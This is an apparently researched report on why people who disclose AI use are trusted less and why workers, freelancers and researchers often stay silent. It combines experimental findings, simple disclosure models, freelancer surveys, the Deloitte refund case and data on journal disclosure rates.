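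Part of that 9% may be reasonable. Good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if a chatbot wrote much of it, so a reviewer who knows nothing else about the engineer has grounds to lower the rating. The identical-work design can't separate this inference from prejudice, because disclosing AI use changes how much the same code reveals about the engineer's skill. The gap between groups is harder to defend. A chatbot's help weakens the evidence equally for women and men, so the larger penalty for women suggests that some reviewers already doubted women's ability and took the disclosure as confirmation.

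In spring 2026, Atlassian ran an experiment in which 961 US knowledge workers evaluated the same email from an imaginary colleague, summarising a business proposal. A short note explained how the colleague had done the work, and only some versions mentioned AI. Participants who read about AI were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague to a senior leader for a high-visibility project. They also thought the colleague less principled and, in the company's headline, "10x lazier". That multiple is hard to interpret without the underlying figures, because the share of participants who called the colleague lazy could have been 2% without the mention of AI and 20% with it, or 5% and 50%.

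Atlassian varied the reason that the colleague gave for using AI. When the note said that AI had saved the colleague time, 45% of participants rated the colleague's effort as good and 43% would have recommended the colleague. When it said that AI had supported the team and the client, the figures rose to 56% and 51%. Saving time may have been received less well because it can suggest laziness. With either reason, the colleague was still rated much lower than when the note didn't mention AI. Schilke and Reimann's participants also penalised people who described their AI use in reassuring terms, though those results concern trust rather than effort.

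### Authenticity in creative work and personal messages

Readers rate creative writing lower when they believe an AI model wrote it or helped to write it, even though someone reading a short story for pleasure has little practical need to know how skilled or hard-working its author is. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports this result from 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people. Ratings dropped by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school.

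The experiments mainly tested whether the penalty could be removed. According to PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, the first five tested whether it depended on the content of the writing. Others tried remedies that earlier research had suggested. The penalty persisted across different kinds of writing and ways of rating it, and despite several of the remedies. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the penalty, as people who thought the writing less authentic also liked it less. The 6% drop is modest, but it applies to ratings of the text, while the larger percentages in the trust experiments apply to judgments of people. The two figures therefore don't show that readers are more forgiving of writers than clients are of designers.

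Florida International University's *AI may boost productivity* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants evaluated a video game soundtrack. *What Happens To A Creator's Reputation When AI Enters The Process?* (Carnevale, 2026) reports that disclosing AI involvement made audiences reconsider the creator's standing, whether the creator was a first-year student or an Oscar-winning composer. If the penalty came only from doubts about skill, the composer should have escaped most of it, since few people doubt that a celebrated composer can compose.

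Carnevale also reports that an employee who stated outright that no AI was involved was evaluated no better than one who said nothing. A denial should have helped if people were suspicious of silence, so apparently they were not.

People who use AI to write personal messages are criticised more for seeming not to care than for lacking skill. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes six studies by Claessens, Veitch and Everett, in which 3,935 participants judged people much more harshly for using AI on social tasks than for using it to write code or organise schedules. Everett's explanation is that using AI for a social task suggests that a person cares less about it "and what it represents". This is compatible with the penalty that Acar and colleagues found for code, because a manager may see nothing wrong with an engineer using a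 chatbot and still conclude that the engineer is less able.

In two studies reported in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues had 399 people respond to imagined situations. Participants thought that a message labelled as AI-assisted revealed less about the sender's moral character. Someone who sends a warm thank-you note therefore gets less credit for it if it is labelled. By the same logic, someone who sends a cold or tactless message should be judged less harshly if it is labelled. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins (2026) found a penalty both for messages that AI wrote entirely and for messages it only helped with.

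### Recipients who suspect nothing

Participants in these experiments learn about AI use, but most people who receive an email learn nothing about how the sender wrote it. Zhu and Molnar (2025) compared the two situations in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*. In November 2024 they asked 647 US adults to imagine receiving an email from someone called Alex. It was a thank-you note from a friend, an application for a nanny job, a cover letter for a data analyst job, or feedback from a colleague. ChatGPT had written all the emails, and the researchers had lightly edited them.

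One group read that Alex had written the message word by word. Another read that Alex had generated it with a chatbot and changed nothing. A third read that Alex might have done either, and the last group read nothing about AI. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity, intelligence and diligence. The researchers combined these ratings into a single score, with an overall average of about zero.

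| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote the message | 0.39 |
| A chatbot wrote the message | −0.94 |
| It could be either | 0.13 |
| Nothing about AI | 0.43 |

The gap between the chatbot and human versions is 1.69 standard deviations, several times the gap in the warehouse study. The disclosure was also about as unfavorable as it could be, since Alex hadn't changed a word. People who were told nothing about how the message was written rated Alex as highly as those who read that Alex had written it unaided. They seem to have assumed a human author without thinking about it.

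The group that read "it could be either" makes it possible to estimate how suspicious people become once someone raises the subject. Suppose that their impression of Alex is a weighted average of the impression they would have of a human writer and the impression they would have of a chatbot user, and that the weight is the probability they assign to AI use. Then:

**probability of AI use = (uncertain − human) ÷ (AI − human) = (0.13 − 0.39) ÷ (−0.94 − 0.39) ≈ 0.19**

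Even after a reminder, participants judged Alex as if there were about a one-in-five chance that a chatbot had written the message. The implied chance was lowest for the cover letter, at 14%, although job applicants have an obvious reason to get help.

Zhu and Molnar call these impressions "overly positive" because 46% of the participants had used AI to write or edit a message to someone in the previous two weeks. But the share of people who used AI is little guide to the share of messages it helped write. On average, participants had used it this way on about two days out of 14, and many will have had only a sentence or two tidied up. The share of ordinary emails that people copied unchanged from a chatbot in late 2024 may well have been below one in five. Anyone who assumed that a friend had written a thank-you note was probably right most of the time. The experiment does establish that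 recipients make no allowance for AI until someone prompts them.

A second experiment seven months later, with 654 people, gave the same result. The new material included a text message apologising for a cancelled dinner and an online dating profile (Dolan, 2026, *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages*). This time participants also estimated how much effort the sender had made and how accurately the message reflected the sender's feelings. Those two judgments fully accounted for the penalty, so laziness and authenticity are both part of the explanation. People value a carefully worded apology partly because it took effort to write, and using a chatbot saves that effort.

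*The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages, also found that readers did not suspect AI use when the writing was of professional quality. When the AI use was announced at the start, readers found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but they thought no worse of the institution behind it. Readers who found out afterwards trusted the source much less.

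### Research abstracts and other exceptions

*LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) reports a benefit rather than a penalty. Its 69 participants all had some training in statistics or computer science, and most had or were working towards a doctorate. They read abstracts of machine-learning papers in three versions: the original, from before ChatGPT came out; the original as edited by Llama 3.1 8B, a small AI model; and an abstract the model wrote from the rest of the paper. Some participants knew which version they were reading. The others had to guess, and did no better than chance.

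Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "The abstract is trustworthy" on a scale from −2 to 2. The average ratings for trust were as follows.

| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Human-written, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

In Akpinar and colleagues' data, disclosure increased trust only where a human had written the original abstract. Abstracts that AI wrote by itself scored 0.54 with disclosure and 0.51 without, which are practically the same, so the data show neither a gain from disclosure nor a penalty. Akpinar and colleagues conclude that disclosure increased trust in every version, but their significance tests compared each score with zero, the neutral point, and not with each other. For the AI-written abstracts, 0.54 passed that test and 0.51 did not.

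Readers also trusted human-written abstracts more when they knew that a human had written them. These abstracts involved no AI, so the extra trust can't be a reward for being honest about using it. A more likely cause is that the other readers had to guess who or what had written the abstracts. They looked for robotic phrasing and awkward grammar, while informed readers paid more attention to whether the abstract reported its results properly. Zhu and Molnar likewise found that merely raising the possibility of AI lowered people's opinion of Alex. If a third group had read the abstracts without any mention of AI, it might have trusted them as much as the informed readers did, and the apparent benefit of disclosure would disappear.

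This can't be the whole explanation, because Zhu and Molnar's participants still preferred an Alex who might have used AI to one who certainly had. The readers and the task probably matter too. Every participant in the abstract study had used AI models, and the researchers classed 39% of them as "Disclosure Advocates", who like the technology and want authors to be open about using it. They were also judging a research summary, which readers want to be clear but have little reason to want to be heartfelt.

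Participants' choices are stronger evidence in favour of disclosure. After rating one version, they saw all three and picked a favourite. The AI-edited abstract was chosen by 55% of those who knew which was which, while no version was significantly more popular among those who had to guess. Both groups saw the same texts, so knowing that AI had polished a human's writing seems to have made it more appealing. For this audience, admitting to AI editing looks safe and may even help.

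Results in journalism are mostly negative, with some exceptions. Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026), in *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, describe earlier research as mostly finding that disclosure makes readers consider the news less trustworthy. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) found that some AI disclosures in news writing don't reduce trust and that the amount of detail matters. Lower trust also doesn't necessarily make a message less persuasive. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested 1,601 Americans and found that messages were just as persuasive with an AI label as without one.

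### Raters who use AI, and the passage of time

People who use AI themselves are more lenient, as one would expect if unfamiliarity causes the penalty, but how much more lenient varies from study to study. In the hiring task, the people who turned AI users away were those who didn't use AI. Schilke and Reimann found a weaker penalty among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it did not disappear, and Reimann told Ober that the penalty held even among frequent users. Molnar, writing in The Conversation, reports that people who used AI at least every other day judged senders who disclosed it only slightly less harshly, and were no more inclined to suspect AI when nobody mentioned it.

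Atlassian found the largest exception. Its participants rated their own team's attitude to AI on a scale from "prohibited" to "celebrated". Where teams celebrated AI, the difference in perceived laziness almost disappeared, and participants rated the colleague who disclosed AI use as more efficient than the one who didn't mention it. Atlassian concludes that companies can remove the penalty by changing their culture, but the study didn't assign workers to teams at random. Teams that celebrate AI are concentrated in technology, where people who already like AI tend to work, and these people might have judged the colleague just as generously at any other company. Changing the culture of a company in another industry may therefore not have the same effect.

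Schilke and Reimann's theory predicts that the penalty will shrink as AI use becomes routine. If people object first to AI use because it is unusual, they should stop objecting once it is common, even if they have unexamined doubts about effort or sincerity. The Atlassian result for teams that celebrate AI fits this prediction. The overall result fits less well, because the penalty was still large even though nearly everyone in the company's survey that spring used AI at work. Perhaps using AI has become ordinary faster than mentioning it has. A note saying that a colleague wrote an email with AI may still stand out when everybody else does the same without saying so.

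The experiments may exaggerate this effect. Participants know almost nothing about the imaginary colleague, so one line about AI strongly affects their judgment, whereas real coworkers have years of other evidence. Schilke and Reimann acknowledge that they studied trust between strangers and that established relationships may work differently. The case of the Oscar-winning composer suggests that a good reputation offers little protection, but reading about someone's reputation is different from having worked with them. The experiments may also understate the effect, because participants had nothing to lose. Schilke and Reimann expect harsher reactions when the stakes are higher or the AI use keeps recurring. A client who has paid for a consultant's own judgment, for example, has more reason to mind than a volunteer reading about an imaginary colleague.

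It is unclear whether the penalty is already shrinking. Michigan Ross says that it could persist, diminish or reverse, and University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* makes no firm prediction either. The Atlassian experiment can't be compared with those of 2024 and 2025 because it used different questions and a different task. To find a trend, researchers would have to repeat one experiment unchanged over several years. Zhu and Molnar came closest, with two experiments seven months apart, but they changed the messages in between. In both experiments, people disliked AI-written messages and failed to suspect any.

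## Why employees and freelancers stay silent

A worker who has used a chatbot can mention it and accept some loss of trust, or keep quiet and risk a larger loss if someone finds out. The choice depends partly on the size of each loss and the chance of getting caught.

### When silence pays

Let d be the cost of disclosing AI use, e the cost of exposure, and p the worker's own estimate of the chance of exposure. Disclosing costs d for certain. Silence costs e with probability p, or p × e on average. On reputation alone, silence pays when:

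**p × e < d, which is the same as p < d ÷ e**

Suppose d, the loss from disclosure, is 10 points and e, the loss from exposure, is 20. Silence is then the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is below 50%. A consultant who puts that chance at 10% expects to lose 2 points by staying silent and 10 by disclosing. She would do better by disclosing only if the loss from exposure were more than ten times the loss from disclosure. The numbers are illustrative, since the experiments on trust show that exposure does more damage than disclosure but don't give a ratio that would hold for a real job.

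An employer can add a sanction s, such as a formal warning, for breaking a disclosure rule. It applies only to people who stay silent and get caught, so silence is now the better choice when p × (e + s) < d. A sanction of 20 lowers the threshold for p from 50% to 25%, but another 20 lowers it only to about 17%. The consultant who puts her chance of exposure at 10% will stay silent until the sanction passes 80. If she thinks nobody can find out, no sanction will change her decision.

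*I Use AI at Work*, an article by Schilke and Reimann for the Mexican business school EGADE, recommends that organisations with mandatory disclosure enforce it, for instance with AI detectors, and foster a culture that accepts AI use. In the model, enforcement raises p and an accepting culture lowers d. Announcing a rule does neither by itself, because Schilke and Reimann's experiments found the same kind of penalty for mandatory disclosures as for voluntary ones.

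Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, built a fuller model of the same choice for content platforms. Viewers value work less when it is labelled as AI-generated, and less still if the platform catches the creator hiding it. The platform's detector is imperfect, and creators who get caught face a penalty. These creators also decide whether to use AI at all, whereas the consultant has already used her chatbot. A disclosure mandate can therefore reduce AI use instead of making it more open, and in the model this is the main effect when AI content is of low quality. Wu and colleagues conclude that a mandate suits the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both intermediate, and that even then it leaves creators as a group worse off.

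The simple version also leaves out conscience. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of AI disclosures in economics working papers, accounts for the discomfort authors feel when they withhold the truth, even if nobody finds out. If silence causes the consultant 4 points of discomfort, her threshold drops from 50% to 30%. The study's data also suggest that reputation isn't the only factor. When a solo paper acknowledges AI, readers know who used it, while a co-author can hope that readers suspect someone else. Reputation alone should therefore make solo authors more reluctant to disclose, but the study found extra disclosures on solo papers.

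Repeated work for the same client can change the result considerably. Suppose the consultant will do 20 jobs for one client, disclosure would lower the client's opinion of her only once, and she risks exposure on every job. Silence is then the better choice only if the chance of exposure across all 20 jobs is below 50%, or about 3.4% per job. A freelancer who doesn't expect more work from the client lacks this reason for caution.

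For some people d is negative, because they are proud of their skill with AI and have clients or managers who value it. They gain by disclosing, no matter how likely they are to be found out. Many people on the Atlassian teams that celebrated AI may be in this position.

### The unravelling argument

According to a well-known argument in economics, silence shouldn't protect anyone. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains it with boxes of apples. A box holds from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The law forbids lying but not silence. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller says "at least six", the buyer concludes that there are exactly six. The seller can't gain by being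 vague, so he states the true number.

Economists call this unravelling. When there are many sellers, the one with the best goods speaks first. Buyers then think less of those who stay silent, so the seller with the second-best goods speaks too, and so on down. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may withhold facts about a product but can't misstate them. The buyer's best response is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and the salesman's best response to that is to reveal everything relevant to the purchase.

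If the argument held for AI assistance, people who had used none would say so. Others would then take silence as a sign of AI use, so someone who had used a chatbot only to correct punctuation would disclose it to avoid being taken for someone who had pasted in a whole draft. Eventually only the heaviest users would stay silent, and everyone would know what their silence meant, so employers would not need disclosure rules.

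Milgrom's result holds only if communication costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding information. Grossman likewise considers statements that a third party can cheaply check after the sale, such as the weight of a diamond. These conditions rarely hold for AI assistance.

Workers who use AI only lightly ought to be among the first to disclose it, but they often do better by keeping quiet. A worker who mentions that a chatbot fixed her commas brings up AI with a client who may not have been thinking about it. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, even when they had used it only for proofreading.

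Someone who used no AI has trouble proving it. Grossman mentions a doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague for anyone to verify. "I wrote this without AI" is more precise, but a client still can't easily verify it, and a heavy user can say it just as easily. The chain can't start because honest non-users can't set themselves apart. This may also be why the employee in Carnevale's account gained nothing by denying AI use.

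The argument also needs an audience that thinks badly of silence. Zhu and Molnar call concealment a rational strategy for senders who expect a penalty, yet their recipients made no allowance for it. Suspicion can be added to the model. Let q be the probability that the audience assigns to AI use when the worker says nothing, and assume that a silent worker whom nobody exposes loses q × d. Silence then pays when:

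**p × e + (1 − p) × q × d < d**

If the audience suspects nothing, q is zero and the threshold stays at 50%. When told that a chatbot might have written the message, Zhu and Molnar's participants behaved as if q were about 0.19, which lowers the threshold only to about 45%. If the audience always assumed AI use, q would be 1 and no one would gain by staying silent, as in Grossman's market.

Audiences may be slow to become suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Clients seldom get such feedback, because usually nobody tells them afterwards which reports came from a chatbot.

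Unravelling is often incomplete even where facts are easier to check than AI use. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) cites food labels, which makers of healthy products tend to add voluntarily and makers of unhealthy ones often don't. When labels become mandatory, people change what they buy. Employers have no test for AI use in a paragraph that is as dependable as a laboratory test for sugar in a cereal.

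*Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) presents uncertainty about what the audience wants as a reason for staying silent. A freelancer who uses AI faces this uncertainty when bidding for work, because a client might either admire the efficiency or cancel the contract.

### What freelancers tell clients

For *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, Hwang, Wong and colleagues (2026) interviewed 41 freelancers, surveyed another 100, and asked 145 clients similar questions. They then showed the clients' AI policies to 100 new freelancers and asked what the policies allowed. About 79% of the freelancers used AI. Clients were mostly in favour, with 39% wanting freelancers to use it as much as possible and only 14% discouraging it altogether.

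The interviews produced five approaches to disclosure.

| Approach | Freelancers (of 41) |
|---|---|
| Disclose only if the client asks | 16 |
| Disclose, but stress that AI only helped | 9 |
| Decide according to the project | 8 |
| Disclose from the outset | 5 |
| Do not disclose | 3 |

The most common approach is to leave AI use unmentioned without falsely denying it. If these freelancers' accounts are accurate, many clients could learn about AI use by asking. The answer might be brief, though, since freelancers who waited to be asked typically gave a general reply, such as that they had used AI "as a helper".

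Their reasons only partly fit the model. Most said they kept quiet because AI had become so ordinary that mentioning it felt awkward, like discussing with a boss which software to use for email, and not because they were afraid. Awkwardness can count as part of d, but the experiments measured loss of reputation instead. People may also prefer to describe their silence as good manners rather than fear, especially to an interviewer.

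Freelancers' estimates of p, the chance of discovery, are more surprising. The platforms offered no tool for detecting AI, yet nearly two-thirds of freelancers believed that clients could spot it most of the time by looking at the work. If the chance of discovery is 75%, silence makes sense only when exposure would do less than about a third more harm than disclosure. Many freelancers seem to have thought it would do much less harm than that. One reasoned that a client who could see the AI use and didn't object had given "a silent 'yes'". Clients were less sure they could tell, rating their confidence in recognising AI use at 3.1 out of 5. Freelancers may therefore mistake a client's silence for consent when the client hasn't noticed the AI use.

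Freelancers also inferred permission to use AI from the terms of a job. They took large batches of work with short deadlines and low pay as a sign that the client expected them to use AI. One described an order for 500 spreadsheet tasks within days as "a clear green light". When clients discussed AI before signing a contract, they usually indicated only whether they were broadly for or against it.

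In the surveys, 54% of freelancers thought disclosure was unnecessary, compared with 41% of clients. About 26% of clients expected freelancers to disclose AI use without being asked, but only 9% of freelancers said they would. Most freelancers knew that a client who objected could end the contract or demand a refund, and said they would probably accept that. They thought few clients would object and that the gains from AI were large. Asked about the risk of losing payment for finished work, one said that "it doesn't matter that much once you get your next contract". The model predicts this behavior when people work together only briefly.

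Written policies left it unclear which uses of AI were allowed. Freelancers and clients both counted proofreading as minor use, but freelancers also counted drafting emails, which clients considered major if the emails went to customers. All the clients classed generating ideas as major, while many freelancers thought early brainstorming was minor. A policy that permits AI "for minor tasks" therefore means different things to the client who wrote it and the freelancer who has to follow it. Other policies called for "common sense" or banned AI on "sensitive topics" without listing the topics. Some headed "No AI use" still allowed it for administration or drafting.

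The sharpest disagreement concerned bans. Clients who prohibited AI expected freelancers who used it anyway to say so, but freelancers often saw a ban as a reason for silence, because disclosure would only confirm that they had broken the rule. The model supports the freelancers' reasoning. Under a disclosure rule, the sanction punishes silence. Under a ban it punishes AI use, so it also applies to anyone who confesses. The threshold becomes:

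**p < (d + s) ÷ (e + s)**

Under a ban with a sanction of 20, and with the same numbers as before, staying silent leaves a worker better off if the chance of exposure is below 75%. Attaching the same sanction to a disclosure rule lowered that threshold to 25%. A ban may still stop people from using AI, and Hwang and colleagues found that freelancers intended to follow explicit policies as they understood them, but a ban gives people who break it little reason to admit it.

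Under policies that allowed AI for some tasks, the mismatch was reversed. Most clients thought disclosure was unnecessary, while about half of the freelancers thought they should volunteer it. Freelancers were therefore most willing to disclose to the clients who minded least. Participants were responding to policies shown on a screen and might act differently in real jobs, but freelancers who had already worked under explicit AI policies interpreted new ones more accurately.

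### Using less AI when an evaluator can see it

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) tested, with money at stake, how much people would give up to avoid looking dependent on AI, which interviews can't show. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 US workers on Upwork, a large freelance platform, to sort blurred images into 16 categories such as cat, clock and truck. In each of 50 rounds, the worker chose a category and then saw an AI recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. Workers knew the AI was right 85% of the time.

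The job paid $10, and 30% of workers would get an offer to repeat it for $20, based partly on scores from a human resources specialist. Almog randomly varied whether the specialist saw only a worker's share of correct final answers or also how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to judge only how accurate each worker would be at the same AI-assisted task.

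| Outcome | AI reliance hidden | AI reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Correct final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |

When their reliance on AI was visible, workers relied on it about 14% less and got, on average, between one and two fewer answers right out of 50. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but it was no more accurate, and they were no better at rejecting bad advice. When Almog randomly cancelled 14% of the switches made by the group with hidden records, that group's gain from AI fell to almost exactly that of the workers whose reliance was visible.

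One version of the visible condition told workers that the specialist already knew about their strong record on the platform. This made no difference, and some workers said it raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. Almog also let workers choose a quality to highlight in public feedback. The share who chose confidence in their own judgment rose from 12% to 26% when they believed the feedback would also reveal whether they had used more AI than average. Effort remained the most popular choice, but the increase suggests that workers feared AI use would make them look unsure of themselves.

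They had reason to fear this, at least from their peers. Almog rehired some of the workers and asked 93 of them to score 20 profiles, paying them according to how accurate a matched worker later was. Each extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, while each extra percentage point of AI reliance lowered it by 0.36. Nobody in the experiment was more accurate alone than the AI, so marking people down for following it is hard to justify as a way to pick accurate workers.

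Almog's own model shows how such a penalty changes decisions. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever she is less sure of her answer than the AI is reliable. If each switch also costs her standing, the rule becomes:

**switch if own confidence < AI reliability − penalty for switching**

If the AI is 85% reliable and the peers' penalty is 0.36, she would switch to the AI's answer only when she is less than 49% sure of her own. If she is 60% sure about an image, she would keep her answer even though the AI's is more likely to be right.

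Workers in this experiment could not hide their use of AI, and the AI suggested labels for pictures rather than drafting text. The experiment is therefore evidence about d, not about silence itself. It shows that workers will give up accuracy, and with it some chance of better-paid work, to look less reliant on AI. A worker with a chatbot on a private account can often avoid both losses by using it and saying nothing.

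### Disputes over employers' rules

Employees have more rules to follow than freelancers, but those rules are often unclear. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026), a feature for the HR-services company Deel, cites a Littler survey in which 68% of employers had a formal AI policy, up from 38% a year earlier. In a 2025 Laserfiche survey, only 36% of employees said their workplace had clear policies and approved tools. The surveys were taken at different times, so part of the gap may reflect new policies, but staff may also find their employer's policy unclear or never have read it.

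Kriszta Grenyo, chief operating officer of Suff Digital, told Caldwell that her company had never said what counted as acceptable use of AI. It then found that some employees were polishing emails with AI and others were pasting sensitive information into it. Without stated rules, employees can't tell which of these uses the company would object to. Someone who mentions a harmless use may also prompt questions about their other uses.

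Other employers restrict AI tools while pushing for the results that AI makes possible. Gabriella Goddard, who coaches leaders on AI, described a colleague who used a personal subscription because the approved tool gave worse answers. Goddard thought the colleague wanted to do better work. But an employee who does this can't fully disclose the help without admitting to an unapproved account, so the penalty for using one discourages disclosure, as a penalty under a ban would. Freelancers told Hwang and colleagues about similar pressure from the market, where those who avoided AI risked falling behind competitors who charged half as much.

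Even when a company openly encourages AI use, employees may not know how much disclosing it will hurt them. Minh Pham, a finance manager at Microsoft, said the company expects his team to use AI but offers little specific guidance on how to weigh AI-assisted work in a performance review. Summaries that used to take his team a day were ready in an hour, and he had trouble telling how much of the improvement came from his staff's judgment. He now asks people to explain their reasoning. An employee who understands her work can then demonstrate that understanding whether or not she used AI, which should lower d.

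An employee who reveals that AI lets her finish a day's work by ten in the morning may be given more work, or her employer may decide that it needs fewer people. Exposure would reveal the same time savings, so the fear of these outcomes belongs on both sides of the model, as the sanction under a ban does, and it raises the threshold for silence.

Layoff figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Caldwell reports ResumeBuilder's finding that nearly 63% of people already anxious about layoffs never told a manager that AI was doing the work, so the figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for all workers. At companies that had already cut jobs, the figure was 74%, but those companies may differ from others in other ways, including how much AI their staff use. Almog tried to exclude fear of replacement from his experiment by fixing the number of second jobs in advance, so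 workers who worry about their jobs may react more strongly to being watched than his participants did.

Paula Pinzon, who audits companies' use of AI, thinks that people hide it mainly out of pride rather than fear of punishment. In her experience, admitting AI use feels to them like admitting that the work isn't theirs. If she is right, a promise not to punish anyone will achieve less than employers hope. At another company in Caldwell's feature, though, an employee became more open about AI once his employer explained that it was monitoring the network for security, not productivity.

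### Client contracts and the Deloitte refund

A client who pays for expertise may object to AI use even when the work is good. Grant Wycliff, president of Carolina Georgia Sound, told Caldwell that he had used Claude on a technology assessment and finished it in hours instead of a full day. He was unsure how the client would react, so he told them that "improved tools" had made his research and writing more efficient. He called this true but "intentionally vague". Without knowing what had changed, the client had little basis for asking whether the price should change too.

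Deloitte refunded A$97,587 to the Australian government after its undisclosed use of AI in a report went wrong. The refund was about 22% of the contract, which was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The department kept the rest of the work. A spokesman said that the substance of the review stood and that its recommendations hadn't changed (RealKM, *Deloitte AI report*, 2025). The corrected version named the AI system, an OpenAI model that Deloitte had used through Microsoft's Azure service.

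The refund doesn't measure e, because the department was also paying for references that didn't exist. It would have had grounds for complaint even if a junior employee had made them up. Disclosure would probably have done Deloitte little harm. The department had already approved some AI use, so a note about the citations would hardly have shocked it, and might have prompted someone to check them before publication. If anyone at Deloitte weighed silence against disclosure, they probably chose badly, even if the risk of exposure looked small.

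In November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that a second Deloitte report, for a government client in Canada, contained fabricated research. No refund had been announced by then.

Cases like these make exposure look more likely than it is for most users. The clue in the Australian case was an invented book, which a consultant who checks every reference would not leave in. On Prolific, researchers paid for nearly all the submissions known to have broken a ban on AI. The Australian department has said that future consultancy contracts may include stricter rules on AI-generated content, according to NDTV. Such rules would increase the penalty but do little to make exposure more likely unless someone in the department also checked the footnotes.

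## Disclosure rules in universities and research publishing

Academic journals began requiring disclosure of AI use earlier than most employers. In 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, whose guidance many journals follow, stated that AI can't be an author and that researchers must disclose their use of it. Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley and other large publishers wrote similar rules. Researchers can search millions of published papers for signs of AI use and for any mention of it, whereas a consultant's report often stays with the client.

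### AI text in journals with and without a policy

He and Bu (2025) looked up the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025 for *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, which the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences published in 2026. About 70% of the journals had a policy. Nearly all of those, 3,556 journals, allowed authors to use AI but required them to disclose it. Another 27 banned it, and two allowed it without requiring disclosure. By October, almost 800 more journals required disclosure.

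He and Bu then estimated how much AI text there was in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their main method relies on adjectives, because AI models use some of them much more often than human authors do. Suppose that a certain adjective appears in 1 of every 100 human abstracts and 11 of every 100 AI abstracts. If it turns up in 3 of every 100 abstracts published in one month, the simplest explanation is a mixture:

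**AI share = (observed − human) ÷ (AI − human) = (3 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1) = 0.2**

The real calculation uses all the adjectives at once and finds the AI share that makes their observed frequencies most likely. By this measure, AI text increased greatly from 2023. It grew fastest in the physical sciences, in open-access journals and in papers from countries where English isn't the main language. It grew about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without one. Three other detection methods gave similar trends.

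This is weaker evidence against the rules than it seems. Of the journals that require disclosure, 97% allow AI for writing and editing, so authors could comply fully without using AI any less. Wu and colleagues' model of content platforms predicts that a disclosure mandate can discourage AI use, but the platform in their model has a detector and penalises the creators it catches. Most journals have no comparable way to detect undisclosed AI use.

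He and Bu also didn't know when each journal had adopted its policy. A journal that introduced a rule in December 2024 counts as having one throughout, even for papers it published in early 2023, which would partly hide any effect the rule had. Review also takes months, so an author may have submitted a paper before the rule existed. He and Bu accept that their results don't necessarily mean the policies are ineffective.

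### One disclosure for every 40 papers

The researchers He and Bu obtained the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76, or 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025. For those three months, they estimated that about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it.

He and Bu calculated the figure of 40 papers by dividing the estimated AI share, which must have been about 17%, by the disclosure rate. Their method works on groups of papers, so it can't be used to identify which ones contain AI text. It also can't distinguish between AI writing a sixth of the papers outright and AI contributing a sixth of the wording to all of them. If many papers each had a little AI help, the true number of AI-assisted papers per disclosure would be well above 40.

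The ratio may overstate rule-breaking in other ways. The method can't distinguish polishing from drafting, and some publishers don't require authors to disclose light editing. An author who used AI only for that could obey the rule and still count towards the 40. Some journals also take disclosures through a submission form or cover letter, which wouldn't appear in the published text. Formulaic technical prose and the English of non-native speakers can also resemble AI text.

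Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, found a similar ratio by testing articles individually. They ran a commercial AI-text detector on 7,251 articles that the medical journal JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, and only six of those, about one in 33, disclosed AI help with the writing. Some of the 195 were probably false alarms, since the detector had flagged up to 2.2% of a month's articles before generative AI was in common use. By March 2025 it was flagging about 11%, more than that earlier error rate could explain.

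He and Bu suggest that the policies may be persuading some researchers to disclose, but one of their own results gives this little support. About two-thirds of the 76 disclosures came from journals with an AI policy, and about 70% of the journals in the study had such a policy. If papers were spread evenly across journals, the share of disclosures would be roughly the same if the policies had no effect.

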